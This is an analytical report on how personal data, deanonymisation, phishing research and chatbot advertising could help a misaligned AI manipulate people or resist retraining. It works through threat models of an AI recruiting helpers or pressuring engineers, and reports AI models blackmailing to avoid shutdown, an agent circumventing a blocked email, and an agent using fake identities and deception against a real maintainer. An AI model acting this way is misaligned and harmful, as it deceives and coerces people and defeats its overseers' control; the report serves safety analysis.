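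Language models have had much less success with personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested whether several models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from what they had said about their lives. The best correlation between predictions and answers was only 0.05 for whether people called themselves reserved, and 0.17 for whether they said they tended to find fault with others. Earlier predictions from Facebook Likes had higher correlations, but with scores from longer tests, which are less noisy than single answers. Newer models may do better, but part of the problem is that people rarely reveal such traits unless asked.

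### Finding the person behind an account

People often write more frankly under a false name, so an AI that knew who an engineer was might look for the engineer's anonymous accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the accounts, then had language models look for each LinkedIn user's account. The models found about 55 per cent of the right accounts, and 90 per cent of the matches they proposed were correct. An older method found 0.1 per cent when the same share of its matches were correct.

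In another test, an AI agent with web search tried to name 338 Hacker News users from descriptions based on their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

If the first result held for the twelve engineers who are about to retrain an AI, the AI would find six or seven of their accounts and propose about one wrong match. It would probably do worse in practice. Everyone in the test had an account to find, while some of the engineers may have no anonymous account. The people in the test had also publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they may have made little effort to hide.

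People who write more are also much easier to identify. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users by the films they discussed, they identified 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Removing names from a conversation with an AI offers limited protection too. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews in which scientists told an AI about their work. From these, the agent correctly named 9 of 33 scientists, by the researchers' own judgement, and was apparently wrong about two others. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also identified people from redacted conversations with AI. In some of their other tests, agents linked records to named people without being asked to.

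### Background research for a phishing email

The phishing email mentioned earlier, which flattered a researcher about a recent paper, came from an experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about the people in two of the four groups and wrote each a personal email. The researchers judged the tool's information accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. In 8 per cent it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4 per cent it profiled the wrong person.

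| Email | Share of people who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts, the same for everyone in the group | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The research and writing cost about four cents per email. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers 34 minutes per person.

These results are good evidence that an AI can cheaply assemble a useful profile, but weaker evidence that the profile makes an email more effective. The human experts' email, which invited students from any field to join a research project, did as well as the AI's personal emails, even though it relied only on knowing that the recipients were connected to a university. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Heiding and colleagues also expect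 a single email to work less well on a larger and more varied audience.

The participants gave their university and field of work when they signed up, which made the research easier. An AI that knew only a common name would probably profile the wrong person more often. People at universities also tend to have web pages about their work, while a server technician may have little about them online.

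### What chatbot companies hold

Chatbots can learn things that people wouldn't post in public. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied ChatGPT records that users had requested under European privacy law and then donated to researchers. The records contained the users' messages and ChatGPT's replies, with timestamps. ChatGPT also saves "memories", notes about the user that may be useful in later conversations.

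Some chatbots can also read a user's email and calendar if the user connects those accounts. An inbox contains messages from other people, so this can expose information about people who have never used the chatbot.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that separate disclosures can together reveal more than users expect. Suppose the technician asks a chatbot three times in a month whether an email to his manager sounds defensive, then asks how to explain a failed backup. Each question reveals little by itself, but together they suggest that he dreads blame, which no entry in his broker's file suggested.

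A chatbot could also draw personal details out of users in conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated one that tried to work out users' age, sex and where they lived while appearing to chat about other things. It was right 59.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, because testing this on real people would have raised ethical concerns. The experiment therefore can't show how real users would respond.

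A misaligned AI would have the technician's conversations only if it were the chatbot he used or could get into the company's records. A chatbot normally receives only the history of the person it is talking to. If copies of a misaligned model were talking to a million people, each copy might have detailed information about one person but no way to compare that person with the others. The copy talking to the technician might still recognise an opportunity if he had mentioned his job.

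Even so, a more intimate profile may not make the AI much more persuasive, since personalisation added little in the political conversations described earlier.

### Advertising inside chatbots

An AI that couldn't read people's conversations might still use those conversations through advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October, the system was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, though only those on the Free and Go plans see advertisements. Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus have also carried advertisements, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*

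Advertisers on ChatGPT can describe conversations where their product would be relevant. A language model then interprets what the user is trying to do over several messages, and the system runs an auction, according to Osmundson (2026), *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats and memories, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Where personalisation hasn't started, OpenAI says it will ask users first. Until then, the system uses the current topic, the user's general location and the type of device, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

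An AI could also use a profile without seeing it by advertising through OpenAI, which gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the conversations or the users' names. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. It doesn't name complaints about work as a sensitive topic, so an AI might be able to advertise odd jobs to people who are unhappy with their employers.

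Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users*, OpenAI won't use a list to select an audience unless it matches at least 25,000 users. This minimum is much higher than the 100 people Facebook required in 2021, and it rules out a campaign aimed only at the twelve engineers. The engineers may not see advertisements in ChatGPT anyway, because its business plans don't have any.

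OpenAI's terms bar advertisers from uploading data that came from brokers, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm. The ban could be hard to enforce, because an email address looks the same whether a customer supplied it or a broker sold it.

Chatbots are becoming more closely connected to the rest of the advertising industry. The identity-matching company LiveRamp is reportedly expanding its partnership with OpenAI so that advertisers can target their existing customers in ChatGPT (Osmundson (2026), in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*). StackAdapt lets advertisers show more ads on television and other websites to people who saw one in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, notes that nobody has explained how StackAdapt recognizes those people outside ChatGPT.

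OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an advertisement talk to an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). This could matter more than better targeting, because conversations persuade people more than single messages do. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click (OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*). At $4 a click, $400 could start 100 conversations with people who had already shown some interest. A misaligned AI that controlled the sponsored agent could ask them directly about their work.

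### The intention economy

Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn anticipated some of this in a 2024 paper. In the attention economy, companies sell access to what people are looking at. Chaudhary and Penn argued that an "intention economy" could follow, in which companies would sell signals about what people plan to do, possibly before they have made up their minds. Those plans might be as minor as choosing a hotel or as important as choosing a political candidate, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*.

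They argue that conversations are more intimate than records of what people do online. A language model could use conversations to predict which of a person's intentions will last, and advertisers could bid for the chance to influence those intentions. The assistant itself might then steer the conversation. In an example from the University of Cambridge, an assistant reminds a user that they felt overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket they had discussed.

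Courthouse News' *AI might start selling your choices before you make them, study warns* reports that Chaudhary and Penn called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality". Their evidence included public remarks by technology companies, such as a 2023 request from OpenAI for data that expresses human intention. Such remarks show the companies' interests but don't establish what they would build.

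Two years later, part of the forecast has come true. ChatGPT's advertising system interprets people's intentions and holds auctions based on them. But OpenAI says it keeps conversations private from advertisers, labels every advertisement and runs the advertising system separately from the model that writes the answers. If this is true, advertisers can't pay to have ChatGPT steer a conversation.

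A misaligned assistant could recommend a course of action for its own reasons, without an advertiser's involvement, and the user would have trouble telling this from honest advice. It would need the user's trust and some knowledge of their plans, and people give assistants both directly, without a data broker.

### Three kinds of profile compared

| | Bought from a broker | Inferred from public writing | Learned in conversation |
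|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most American adults, including those who write nothing online | Mainly people who post a lot or have a public job | People who use the chatbot or agree to talk |
| Freshness | Mixed: a location may be weeks old and a job years out of date | As recent as the person's latest posts | Current |
| Depth | Contact details, purchases and crude guesses about traits | Facts, opinions and work history, but little reliable evidence of personality | Worries, plans and reasons in the person's own words |
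| Cost | 12 to 32 cents per person in the Duke study, but in bulk | About four cents for background research and an email, or $1 to $4 to try to name an anonymous user | Little per message, but the person has to give their time |
| Visibility to others | The broker and the bank have records of the sale | The AI's developer may have logs of its searches | The person knows about the conversation, and the chatbot company may store it |

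The last row matters most for an AI trying to avoid attention. Reading public posts involves no seller and no payment, so an AI that had escaped its developers could do it almost unnoticed. An AI still under its developers' control would be more likely to be caught through logs of its own activity than by a broker.

### What a broker still adds

Broker data is most useful to an AI for profiling people who write little and never talk to it. A technician with no public posts and no chatbot account may still have a loyalty card, a house and a phone, which leave records that brokers can collect. The broker's guesses about his character are probably poor, but it may have the right address and phone number.

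Location data is also hard to replace. A person's posts may suggest which city they live in, but they rarely show when the person arrives at a particular building, as phone location records can.

Brokers can also link identities more directly than a language model can. A broker can match two records that contain the same email address, while a model has to compare what two accounts reveal and may decline to guess. Both methods can be wrong, but in different ways, so a broker's record could help an AI check a guess it had made from someone's writing.

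An AI doing its own research may use brokers' data without buying it. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which the technology site Futurism asked xAI's Grok for the addresses of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them, and it credited a data broker for some of the information. An AI that finds such details on people-search sites may not need an account or a way to pay. Deleting people's records from those sites would also make an AI's own research less effective.

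The AI probably wouldn't need to buy psychological profiles of the twelve engineers, because it would learn more about their views from their public writing and more about their worries by talking to them. A broker might still supply a private phone number or a home address. For a technician who posts nothing, a broker might be the AI's only way to find out that he works at the data centre and how to contact him. The AI would still have to talk to him, or to someone who knew him, to learn that he dreads blame.

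## Whom an AI would target and what difference profiles would make

The argument's fourth premise is that extra influence would change the AI's prospects. Whether it would depends on whom the AI influences and what they control. For example, an AI might find the technician, learn that he dreads blame and persuade him to leave the server running, but his help would achieve nothing if the engineers then retrained the AI from another machine.

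The uplift for a whole plan is the change in its chance of success. If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of avoiding retraining without a broker's files and a 32 per cent chance with them, the uplift is 2 percentage points, even if the files look alarming.

| Target | Data that would help | How the message would arrive | Who might expose the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Who votes, who is undecided and where they live | Advertisements, feeds and chatbots | Journalists, researchers and platform staff |
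| Possible helpers | Jobs, debts and regular presence at a building | A job advertisement, then emails or calls | Anyone who refuses |
| A few people in key positions | Private contact details, relationships and secrets | Work email, code reviews or an assistant they already use | The targets, who know each other and may expect an attempt |

### Changing a public vote

Suppose an AI wants to defeat a referendum on a law to shut down AI systems that fail a safety test. It can hold a million conversations, and 60 per cent of adults will vote. Assume, generously, that each percentage point of persuasion changes one vote in a hundred.

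An AI with no data about anyone would change about 50,000 votes if its conversations had the 8.3-point average effect of the 2025 political conversations. If it had records of who usually votes, it could talk only to voters and change about 83,000. Personalising the conversations would add 0.43 points, or another 4,300 votes. Choosing the audience therefore helps far more than tailoring the message, but American campaigns already choose theirs using public voting records. More than half of the effect would fade within a month.

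A campaign aimed at a million people would give few of them reason to suspect a plot, but it would leave plenty of evidence for journalists and platform staff. It would also be slow, so it might help an AI trying to prevent a law from passing next year, but not one whose developers planned to retrain it within days.

### Finding a willing helper

An AI looking for a helper needs only one person to agree, but that person has to agree before anyone reports it. Suppose 1 per cent of the technicians it approaches would agree, 2 per cent would report it and the rest would ignore it. If it keeps approaching technicians until one agrees or reports it, it has a one in three chance of finding a helper first.

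If a broker's data doubled the share of people who would agree, the AI's chance of success would rise from one in three to one in two. That gain of 17 percentage points is much more than the data could add to most public campaigns. But if errors in the data also doubled the share who reported the AI, its chance would fall back to one in three.

The AI might get much of this benefit without a profile. People who answer an advertisement for weekend work in data centres have already shown that they have the right skills and want money. A location trail or a list of IT workers would be more useful if the AI needed access to one particular building and nobody who worked there had answered the advertisement.

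### Pressure on a few people

The twelve engineers who are about to retrain the AI are a harder target. If the AI approaches all twelve and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 46 per cent. Profiles good enough to halve each engineer's chance of reporting would reduce the overall chance to 26 per cent, but profiles with mistakes that doubled each engineer's chance would raise the overall chance to 72 per cent.

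The AI could instead approach only the manager who can cancel the retraining. A broker might supply the manager's private phone number, but an AI agent working at the same company might already have the manager's emails. The emails could reveal a secret that the AI could threaten to publish. Such a threat is coercion rather than manipulation, but it depends on the same kind of personal information that manipulation does.

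### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked as agents in fictional workplaces. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair with a colleague, then blackmailed the employee. Models sometimes did this to avoid being shut down.

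The scenario was highly artificial and left the model few ways to compromise. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said the aim was to produce results vivid enough to make the risk feel real to policymakers. That is a reasonable aim, but a scenario chosen to be vivid can't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Similarly, a scenario in which an AI finds a secret just as it faces shutdown may prompt a model to use the secret. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the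 danger, but they want researchers to use proper control conditions and rely less on striking anecdotes.

Anthropic's later research partly supports this criticism. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, which taught it little about how to behave as an agent. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

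The behaviour could do harm even if this explanation is correct. Real inboxes also contain affairs, firings and rushed decisions, and an agent that mistook a real inbox for fiction could send a real threat.

It is also hard to tell how completely Anthropic has solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

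### An assistant that recruited a colleague

Lynch and colleagues also describe a test in which the AI's behavior was closer to recruiting a helper. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate how well a new model resisted attempts to get around its safeguards. Atlas reported this to its managers, who told it to drop the matter. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

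Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who had come to it with her own worries. It gave her the evidence, told her that other laboratories were relying on the false result, and warned that the files might soon disappear. It also told her that she didn't have to act and might lose her job. She eventually posted a question that Atlas had helped her write, in a channel where Atlas couldn't post.

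Atlas had a legitimate concern, and most of what it told Jenny would be unremarkable coming from a friend. But it used her to get around a restriction its employer had placed on it. Another AI played Jenny, so the test doesn't show that a real employee would have agreed. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably count how often models did this.

None of these models used data from a broker. Atlas knew from working with Jenny that she was worried and might be willing to help, which a broker's file would be unlikely to reveal. The blackmailing model found the affair in its employer's email. Commercial data could matter more to an AI outside the company. The campaign that forced a priest out of his post used location data from advertising auctions, so such data can reveal damaging secrets. But the AI would still have to work out which phone belonged to the manager, who might have nothing to hide.

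### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026 a model put pressure on a real person. AISI had challenged agents to hack a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 times with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In nine of those 43, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

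AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, had nothing to do with the test. The agent researched them, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In October, AISI (2026) said the incident had caused no real-world harm.

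AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The agent was trying to finish its assigned task rather than escape or gain power. Even so, nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it chose deception because a person was an obstacle to finishing the task.

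Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. They edited its progress summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the agent continue with simulated tools. With all 16 edits, it kept attacking in every run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

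Mythos 5 often justified itself with poor reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. More data about a target may not help an AI much if it interprets the data this badly.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra also created fake identities. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it described its tools' results as made up. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test more often, so their low rates may not carry over to real work.

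When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles. In one simulated run, it couldn't open an account on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, because it couldn't get an email account or pass the test that screens out bots. So ordinary account checks may stop some agents that would otherwise go ahead.

Järviniemi and colleagues don't report any use of broker data. The maintainer was easy to find because the project was public, and the agent was seeking something from him that only a maintainer could give.

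An earlier case also involved a software maintainer. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In an account reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh notes that the post appeared 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that the agent was running by itself. It is unclear whether its operator had asked for the attack.

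### Why people with these tools have not taken over

Companies, political parties and governments have used personal data to influence people for decades, and none has gained lasting control of a country that way. Acxiom began compiling mailing lists for the Democratic Party in 1969, and the party lost 49 of the 50 states in the 1972 presidential election. This record raises the question of why an AI could turn profiles into lasting power when these organisations could not.

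Part of the explanation is that when one party buys better data, its rivals usually do too, and their efforts partly cancel out. This wouldn't protect people from a secret campaign, because nobody would know to organise against it. But small effects, competing sources of information and people's existing loyalties would limit an AI as much as they limit a party.

People who think an AI would do better usually point to its speed, scale, coordination or patience.

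An AI can research a person and write to them in minutes, but a technician still takes days to answer a job advertisement, and an advertiser still needs thousands of viewers to compare two messages. Speed mainly helps the AI before anyone notices what it is doing. In AISI's case, the unauthorised activity took place over four days, but staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

The ability to hold many conversations at once is a bigger advantage. Conversations persuade people better than advertisements do, and no political party has enough volunteers to hold a million long ones. But a party can now use AI too. Paying $4 a click to start a million conversations would cost $4 million, which a national campaign could afford. A misaligned AI would have a real advantage over other users of these tools only if it already ran a popular chatbot, and it would then have little need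 for advertisements.

Copies of one model might coordinate better than people because they could share an aim without recruiting or paying each other. AISI found some evidence of this. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. But the messages were public, so investigators could read them too. Copies may also share weaknesses, so a method that catches one could catch the rest.

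An AI could send a technician friendly emails for a year without getting bored, but intelligence services also spend years cultivating people. The AI may have less time than they do, because its developers could replace it within months. Patience would help the AI most if it escaped to computers its developers didn't control.

These replies give little reason to expect an AI to gain lasting control of public opinion where parties have failed. The parties' failure is less reassuring about an AI recruiting individual helpers, because fraudsters and spies regularly persuade one person to do one harmful thing. A single favour could be enough for an AI that needed someone to install a server.

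### The middle range of capability

The opposite objection is that an AI capable of taking power wouldn't need advertising. It could break into the systems it wanted, earn money, or persuade people using only what it learned from talking to them. Its plan would work without a mailing list, and buying one would involve a supplier and leave a payment record.

Ready-made tools would make a difference only to an AI in a middle range of capability. It would have to be able to pursue a hidden aim for weeks, use the data sensibly and avoid leaving obvious traces, but unable to easily get the same information or influence in another way. Mythos 5 was probably near the lower end of this range in July 2026. It could invent identities and pursue a real person, but it misjudged who he was, failed to persuade him and set off a security alert.

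The range of capability in which an AI would benefit from buying data also depends on the type of data. For psychological profiles, that range may already be shrinking, because language models can build profiles cheaply themselves and persuade people well without any. A more capable AI would still need a source for phone numbers and people's movements, but it might steal those records instead of buying them.

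An AI can also be strong in one area and weak in another. An AI that was excellent at hacking but poor at conversation might steal a data broker's files and then have little idea what to say to the people in them. A persuasive AI that was poor at hacking would have more reason to buy data or place an advertisement. Nobody knows how long AI systems will have the mix of abilities that makes ready-made tools most useful, but models are improving so fast that it could be a short time.

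### How laboratories and regulators classify manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios that it tracks this ability and has developed new tests for it, including some with human participants. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to the framework in certain areas, intended to identify less extreme risks sooner.

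The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse and has a separate section on misalignment, which includes stealth and a model's awareness of its situation. Both sections would apply to a model that manipulated people for its own ends. Tests of persuasive ability are relevant whether a person or the model chooses the goal, but some safeguards address only misuse by people. Banning an abusive customer, for example, does nothing to stop a model that has a harmful aim of its own.

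In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it mainly through its rules for how models behave and how people may use them. This approach makes sense if the main danger is a political campaign using ChatGPT, because OpenAI can suspend the campaign's account. It is less suited to a model that hides its purpose from OpenAI.

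The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code agree to assess all four. The AISI incident involved three of them, because an agent that had gone beyond its instructions used fake identities to help with a cyberattack.

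A developer could directly measure how much commercial data helps an AI find and recruit a helper. It could give one group of agents realistic but invented broker files and another group only public information, then ask both to recruit a helper from among people who had agreed to take part. Comparing how many agents in each group succeeded before anyone reported them would test the fourth premise better than separate scores for persuasion and stealth.
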